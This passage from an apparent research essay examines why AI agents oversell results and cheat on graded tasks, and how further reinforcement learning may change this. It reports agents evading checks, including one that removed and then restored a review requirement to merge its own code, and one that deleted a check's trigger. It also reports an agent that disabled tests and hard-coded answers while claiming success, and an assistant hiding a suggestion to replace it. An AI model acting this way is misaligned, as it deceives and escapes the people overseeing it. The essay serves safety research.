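Written thoughts about graders seem to be much rarer than overselling. OpenAI confirmed metagaming in only about 0.01% of sampled Codex conversations. The samples come from different companies' models, and a model can think about a grader without writing it down. Still, the difference is so large that most everyday overselling probably happens without written reasoning about a grader. This supports the idea that much of this overselling is reflex.

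In some severe cases of monitor evasion, though, the agent adapted to a particular obstacle, which suggests an aim rather than a reflex. One agent removed the review requirement on a shared project, merged its own code, and then restored the requirement. When an automatic check stopped another agent from making changes it was supposed to delegate, it deleted the check's trigger. But agents in such cases often reasoned that skipping a check was pragmatic, especially for a small change. They seem to have been trying to finish the job quickly, which is different from pursuing reward.

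### Long runs and hard tasks

One of nostalgebraist's readers suggested that supervision matters more than whether a task looks graded. Training tasks usually involve long runs with no person present, while people doing ordinary software work tend to give frequent guidance. The Hugging Face agents ran unsupervised for days. Greenblatt, who reports some of the worst misbehavior, also leaves agents running for long periods, and he found that the agents cheated more as they put more work into a task.

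In an example from the reader's own work, he told an agent to keep going until a few hundred tests passed. When he returned hours later, the agent had reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests that it considered impossible and hard-coded the answers to 10 others. However, a long list of tests to pass also looks very much like a graded episode, so this example fits both explanations.

Difficulty could matter too. Another reader proposed that models cheat as a last resort, when they can't find an honest solution. OpenAI's data support this. The hacking test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the Hugging Face incident. These 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved.

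The incident also mainly involved agents that used exceptionally large amounts of reasoning. Since every task in the test was graded, the appearance of grading can't explain why some tasks led to so much more misbehavior than others. Misbehavior could still require that appearance, with difficulty and long runs determining how far a model goes.

### Separating grading from supervision

Most of the evidence comes either from unsupervised tests that look graded or from ordinary work with a person nearby. An experiment could separately vary whether the work looks graded and whether a person is nearby by giving agents the same coding tasks in four settings. Each letter below is the percentage of runs in which the agent cheats.

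| How the task looks | A person checks in often | The agent runs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Graded | $A$ | $B$ |
| Like ordinary work | $C$ | $D$ |

Researchers could make a task look graded by using a benchmark's format and showing a score after each attempt. They could make it look ordinary by having a simulated developer ask for the same work partway through a messy conversation. The agent should have the same tools, time and opportunities to cheat in all four settings. The person checking in should ask only about progress, because useful advice would make the task easier and reduce the need to cheat. Researchers should also include equal numbers of impossible tasks in each setting, to measure the effect of difficulty.

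The average effects are then:

$$\text{looking graded} = \frac{(A-C)+(B-D)}{2} \qquad \text{running alone} = \frac{(B-A)+(D-C)}{2}$$

If the four rates are $A=30$, $B=34$, $C=4$ and $D=6$, looking graded adds 27 percentage points and running alone adds only 3, as nostalgebraist would expect. If they are 6, 30, 4 and 26, looking graded adds 3 points and running alone adds 23, which favors his reader's explanation. A combined effect could also be missed in these averages. With rates of 5, 40, 4 and 6, each feature adds about 18 points on average, but cheating is common only when a task looks graded and the agent runs alone.

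This would show where models cheat, but nostalgebraist also claims that they cheat for different reasons in different settings. Researchers could test this by changing what the model believes the grader prefers, as Højmark and colleagues did. If he is right, the new belief should change the model's behavior when a task looks graded but have little effect when it looks like ordinary work.

### One model, several explanations

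A model can behave differently in different settings while having the same motive. A consistent reward-seeker would stop chasing reward in ordinary use if it expected none there. Another model might pursue reward only when a task looks like its training tasks. To tell the two apart, researchers could give the model an ordinary-looking request and tell it truthfully that a grader will score the result and that they will use the score to calculate a training update. If the model believes them, a consistent reward-seeker should start trying to satisfy the grader, while the other kind should change much less.

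If the second result is common, more than one explanation could be true of the same model. It might seek reward in a hacking test, try to make a long project look finished, and use irritating phrases out of habit in conversation. The forecasters who imagined Agent-3 expected something like this mix. Greenblatt's experience with unfinished projects would then be weak evidence about why agents attacked Hugging Face, and nostalgebraist's pleasant design discussions would be weak evidence about both the unfinished projects and the attack.

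The difference between these settings may not last, because users can make ordinary work look graded. Nostalgebraist notes that many people now give agents an explicit goal and run them in a loop until they reach it, often with automatic messages reporting their progress. If his hypothesis is right, these users may be bringing out the same behavior that evaluators see in tests.

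## What each account predicts as reinforcement learning increases

AI companies keep doing more reinforcement learning, and the four accounts disagree about how this will change the models. The effect also depends on whether companies add training steps on the same tasks, add new kinds of task, or put more effort into grading.

| Account | More steps on the same tasks | More varied tasks | Better graders |
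|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Grows while it outscores the alternatives | Grows | Survives, but causes less cheating |
| Apparent-success-seeking | Grows where looking finished scores better than trying and failing | Grows if the new tasks are hard to check | Shrinks where checking improves, persists elsewhere |
| Learned habit | Rewarded habits get stronger | More habits, each tied to its own setting | Fades once the habit costs reward |
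| Evaluator-approval seeking | Grows where judges or raters do the scoring | Follows the share of tasks that judges score | Changes how the model tries to please, not whether it tries |

Højmark and colleagues make most of the forecasts in the first row. They argue that keeping track of the grader helps a model get more reward under almost any reward function, so more training should make models more likely to discover this strategy. Models that understand their situation better should also discover it sooner, even without more training. The last row is close to Byrnes's view that each kind of grader produces its own kind of misbehavior. The remaining forecasts are mostly inferences from the definitions.

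The accounts' predictions differ most clearly when graders improve. Apollo Research's *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* argues that reward-seeking is hard to remove because developers can't reward a model for not trying to get a high reward. Better grading should slow the growth of reward-seeking, because it leaves fewer cases where the model gains by ignoring what its developers want. But training still can't penalize a reward-seeker that now behaves well.

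Reinforcement learning is more likely to remove a habit, as long as the habit lowers the agent's reward. Once developers correct the mistaken tenth test in the squaring task, the line that returns 5 makes the agent fail, so further updates remove the habit of writing it.

Graders may not improve fast enough to test any of these predictions. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) cites a report from Anthropic that exploits and loopholes had begun to appear faster than developers could filter or fix them.

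### When reward-seeking should win

*Physics of RL* (2026) is an attempt to make the forecast about variety exact. It sorts every training attempt by whether the model reasons about how to get reward. Diversity is the number of training environments, and the prior is the probability, before reinforcement learning begins, that the model reasons about reward.

Let $p$ be the current probability that the model reasons about reward, $a$ its average reward when it does, and $b$ its average reward when it doesn't. The essay calls $b$ the local skill, because it comes from rules of thumb that work in one environment. The overall average reward is $pa + (1-p)b$. Training raises both $a$ and $b$, each in proportion to how often the model uses that approach, and changes $p$ so that the model uses the higher-scoring approach more often. Gains in one environment partly carry over to the others.

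In a simplified version with $n$ identical environments, following the gradient of the average reward gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = N\,p(1-p)(a-b), \qquad N = 1 + (n-1)c$$

$$\frac{d}{dt}\ln\frac{b}{1-b} = (1-p)\,b(1-b)$$

Here $c$ is the fraction of a gain in reward-seeking that carries over from one environment to another, so $N$ is the effective number of environments that push reward-seeking up at once. Gains in local skills don't carry over, so each local skill has to improve by itself.

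In the two equations, reasoning about reward has an early advantage, but it is rare, so training seldom reinforces it. As the local skill improves, the advantage disappears. While $p$ is small, $1/p$ falls at a rate of about $N(a-b)$, which makes it easy to work out whether reasoning about reward becomes common before then.

Suppose attempts that reason about reward earn 0.8 on average and the others start at 0.2. These numbers are illustrative, and I hold the 0.8 fixed because the model rarely practices this kind of attempt. The advantage, summed over the time the local skill takes to reach 0.8, is about 3.9. If the model starts by reasoning about reward in a fraction $p$ of one in a thousand attempts, $1/p$ starts at 1,000. With a single environment it falls only to 996, which has no noticeable effect. With 100 environments and full transfer it falls to about 610, so $p$ is still below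 0.2%. At around 260 environments it falls far enough for reward-seeking to take over before the local skills catch up.

| Starting probability | Environments needed, full transfer | Environments needed, 10% transfer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 26 | 250 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 260 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2,600 | 26,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the starting probability requires about ten times as many environments. On a plot with logarithmic scales on both axes, this boundary is a straight line, and reward-seeking wins on the side with more environments. *Physics of RL* also finds a nearly straight boundary, including in simulations where the environments differ from one another.

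The model's predictions are mainly about variety. It predicts little about the number of training steps because it assumes that training continues until nothing changes.

### What the result depends on

Transfer matters most. If $c$ is zero, $N$ stays at 1 and no number of environments is enough. Reward-seeking also has to transfer better than its rivals do. If local skills carried over equally well in the example above, both sides of the race would speed up together, and adding environments would change nothing. (In the essay's simulations of varied environments the condition is weaker. There, reward-seeking has to help on average and transfer no worse than the direct skills.)

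Thinking about reward also has to help the model. One reader of the essay pointed out that it has a downside, and that if it only works by drawing on local skills, a model would do better to keep improving those skills. The essay assumes that neither kind of skill helps the other, an assumption it calls probably quite unrealistic. Letting local skills help the reward-seeking attempts would favor reward-seeking further, but that version still leaves out the downside of thinking about reward.

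Even if all these assumptions hold, training needn't favor reward-seeking in the strict sense. The same reader noted that arithmetic presumably transfers well too. When another reader asked what the essay meant by reward, its author replied that it doesn't distinguish between a model that reasons about what the grader wants and one that reasons about what will update its weights. A model that seeks the evaluator's approval would therefore count as reward-seeking. The same equations would also favor a general drive to make work look finished, if it scored well in many environments. They therefore support general aims over narrow habits, but don't show which general aim training would favor.

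Some experiments measure whether cheating transfers between problems, but not whether reasoning about reward does. Deng and colleagues ran reinforcement learning 325 times on small models and fitted a simulator to some of the runs. It estimates how much reinforcing a hack on one programming problem raises hacking on the rest. One solution to the problem it ranked as most influential returned the expected answers for three particular inputs and 0 for everything else. But the problems were all similar and had the same loophole. *Countdown-Code* (2026) tested models on different programming problems from the ones they had learned to cheat on. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, 10% to 14% cheated. This modest transfer is consistent with the limited toolkit that Yudelson and Ivanov found.

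*Physics of RL* proposes a more direct test, though I know of no published attempt at it. Researchers would first fine-tune a small model to reason about reward at a chosen rate, then train copies of it on different numbers of environments. If the essay is right, reward-seeking should take over from a lower starting rate in copies trained on more environments.

### How the starting point shapes what training finds

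A second toy model from 2026, by the research group Geodesic, has only one task, so it can't say anything about variety. It is more useful on the effect of additional steps. The model chooses among a few actions, and each update changes the score that the network gives to action $i$ by an amount proportional to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where $\pi_i$ is the probability of the action, $r_i$ its reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward. A common action therefore gets a bigger push than a rare one that is equally good, which makes it more common still.

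In one of Geodesic's cases, an honest strategy succeeds 80% of the time and a hack always succeeds. Suppose that at the start of training, 90% of the model's attempts are failures that earn no reward, 9% use the honest strategy and 1% use the hack. The average reward is then 0.082. The push toward each strategy is its share of attempts multiplied by how far its expected reward exceeds that average. This is 0.09 × 0.718, or about 0.065, for the honest strategy and 0.01 × 0.918, or about 0.009, for the hack. Training therefore strengthens the honest strategy about seven times as much, even though the hack earns more reward per attempt.

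This changes once the failures are gone and the model works honestly 99% of the time. The average reward is then 0.802, so honest work earns slightly less than average. The updates start to favor the hack, very slowly at first. In the idealized mathematical model, the hack always replaces honest work eventually. A developer who stopped training early would see an honest model, even though further training would have made it hack.

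Real training samples a limited number of attempts, so chance affects when a model learns to hack. If the hack appears in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains none about 85% of the time. Sampling the hack early can push one run toward it, while another run goes much longer without adopting it.

Geodesic then applies the same reasoning to motives. Suppose an intended motive and a misaligned one lead to identical behavior in training but not elsewhere. Both earn the same reward, so training more strongly reinforces whichever is more common at the start, and Geodesic proves that in the idealized version its lead can only widen. The training curve would look the same whichever motive became dominant. This suggests that if graders were good enough that reward-seeking gave no advantage, more training would entrench whatever motive the model already had. Developers would then have a strong reason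 to instill the intended motive before reinforcement learning begins.

The two toy models conflict less than they seem to, because their assumptions differ. *Physics of RL* assumes that reward-seeking begins with an advantage in skill, while Geodesic's case about motives assumes no such advantage. Which assumption is closer to the truth depends on how often thinking about the grader helps, and nobody has measured that for a large training run.

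### Exploits before and after reasoning training

In May 2026, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues published the broadest evidence on whether more reinforcement learning produces more cheating. Their test suite has eight settings, five of which involve no coding. In one, a customer service agent is supposed to send every customer a link for rating its work, and the researchers measure whether it withholds the link from angry customers more often than from friendly ones. In another, an email assistant can hide a colleague's suggestion to replace it. Two of the coding settings, like the squaring task, include one test case with a wrong answer.

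In a comparison of four open models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning, the exploit rate rose least in OLMo 3, by 32%. The earlier version of OLMo 3 had already learned from examples of other models' reasoning. The next smallest rise was 56%, for DeepSeek's pair of models.

Exploit rates rose by an average of 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Learned habits explain this gap well, because these models had trained on a lot of coding and mathematics, and habits should be strongest in familiar settings. A reward-seeker might also exploit most often where it recognizes a grader. The 43% rise is harder to explain by narrow habits, since a trick for passing tests gives a model no reason to withhold a rating link. But some of these models had also trained with reward models on a broader range of tasks, so the other settings may not have been entirely new to them.

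Part of the increase may come from greater competence. The earlier models had trouble making any progress in the more complicated settings, such as data entry, and a model often can't cheat on a task it can't do. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also can't tell whether the later models were generalizing from exploits that training had rewarded or from a style of reasoning that training encourages.

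They also varied how much a model could reason before acting, which is different from training it more. Extra reasoning should increase cheating if the model plans it, but might reduce cheating if it is an instinct, because the model has a chance to reconsider. All six models cheated more with a high reasoning budget than with a low one, but for three of them the difference was within the margin of error. Every model had at least one setting in which more reasoning reduced cheating. The two Claude models cheated at least as much with no reasoning as with any amount of it. On average, these results weakly support deliberate cheating, but they are also compatible with a large role for instinct.

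### More steps do not always mean more cheating

The before-and-after comparisons show the effect of one large amount of training, but not how that effect changes as training increases. Smaller experiments track this change more closely, and their results vary a lot.

Deng and colleagues recorded the first step at which at least half of a model's attempts were hacks. Models that hacked more before training didn't always reach that point sooner. Models did reach it sooner when given more attempts at each problem, as one would expect if a hack has to occur before training can reinforce it. If a hack appears in 1% of attempts, 16 attempts have a 15% chance of including one, and 64 attempts have a 47% chance. Starting with easy problems also made models reach that point sooner, perhaps because it leaves the hard ones, where honest solutions are rare, for the end. Four orderings of the same problems,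 which the researchers chose with their simulator, delayed it by 97% on average compared with four ordinary orderings.

Sometimes hacking never takes over. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that, across many variations of reinforcement learning, models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look for hacks. In one control run by Lyu and colleagues, no exploit took hold, and the model gave only 5 trick answers in 76,800 attempts. Both results fit the toy models, in which the starting probability is important.

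When models do start hacking often, something inside them may change first. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, an internal signal crossed its warning level at around step 124, about 40 steps before hacking became frequent. The signal predicted later hacking even in checkpoints that hardly hacked yet. This might be because the model acquires an aim before it often acts on it, or because it has a half-formed habit.

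*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that models trained on judges' scores learned early to exploit a judge's preferences about tone and wording, and later began praising their own work. More training can therefore bring new ways of pleasing a judge. Testing the approval account's main prediction would require varying the share of training that judges score while keeping everything else the same, and nobody seems to have done this.

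### One run of o3

Among frontier models, the clearest trends come from o3, which followed its grader more and metagamed more as training went on. Both trends fit what the reward-seeking account predicts, but they come from a single run. If luck in the early steps matters as much as Geodesic's model suggests, a second run could have turned out differently.

Anthropic also saw thoughts about graders increase while it trained Opus 4.8 and a version of Fable 5, so the increase isn't limited to one run or one company. Those measurements cover how often the models considered a grader, but not how far they would go to satisfy it. The only evidence that a frontier model's behavior came to depend more on its grader comes from just four o3 checkpoints. These checkpoints also can't be used to test the claim about variety, because nobody trained a comparable o3 on fewer kinds of task.

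The newer GPT-6 Astra got about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as GPT-5.6 Sol, and Greenblatt thinks overselling will probably be much less of a problem by April 2027. If companies have kept adding reinforcement learning, something else must be counteracting its effects. Under most of the accounts, better graders or more safety training would do this. Redwood Research nevertheless argued in May 2026 that misbehavior, though still somewhat incoherent, increasingly resembled fitness-seeking. Both could be true, since a model can cheat less often but more purposefully.

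### Does safety training remove the tendency or hide it?

Safety training teaches a model to behave well in situations its developers have thought of. If the model has bad habits, this should improve its behavior in the situations the training covers and leave its behavior elsewhere unchanged. The result is harder to interpret if the model is reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues suspect that such training may only change the model's beliefs about what graders want. The model might conclude that graders check for honesty in one kind of task and for passing tests in another, and behave accordingly in each.

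After safety training, o3 metagamed far less in one test but more in another, and it still cheated on METR's tasks. A reply in the discussion of *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* says the biggest question is how much training undoes the tendency and how much it masks it. The reply adds that we at least know the tendency is "definitely not completely undone". That seems right for o3, although its continued cheating could also come from habits that safety training missed.

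Højmark and colleagues cite one result that points toward masking. In earlier work on training models not to scheme, the benefits carried over significantly less well to new situations when the model had been more aware of its graders during training. If this holds generally, and awareness of graders keeps growing, the same amount of safety training will achieve less with each generation of models.

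Inoculation prompting tells the model during training that the rewarded behavior is wanted. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* predicts that this would slow the growth of reward-seeking but not stop it. The prompting could even backfire if the model hadn't noticed a conflict until the prompt drew attention to one.

Researchers could measure the grader gap in the same model just before and just after safety training. If the training removes reward-seeking, the gap should shrink on coding tasks that the training did not include. If the gap stays large while the model's ordinary behavior improves, the model has probably only learned that its graders now reward good behavior.
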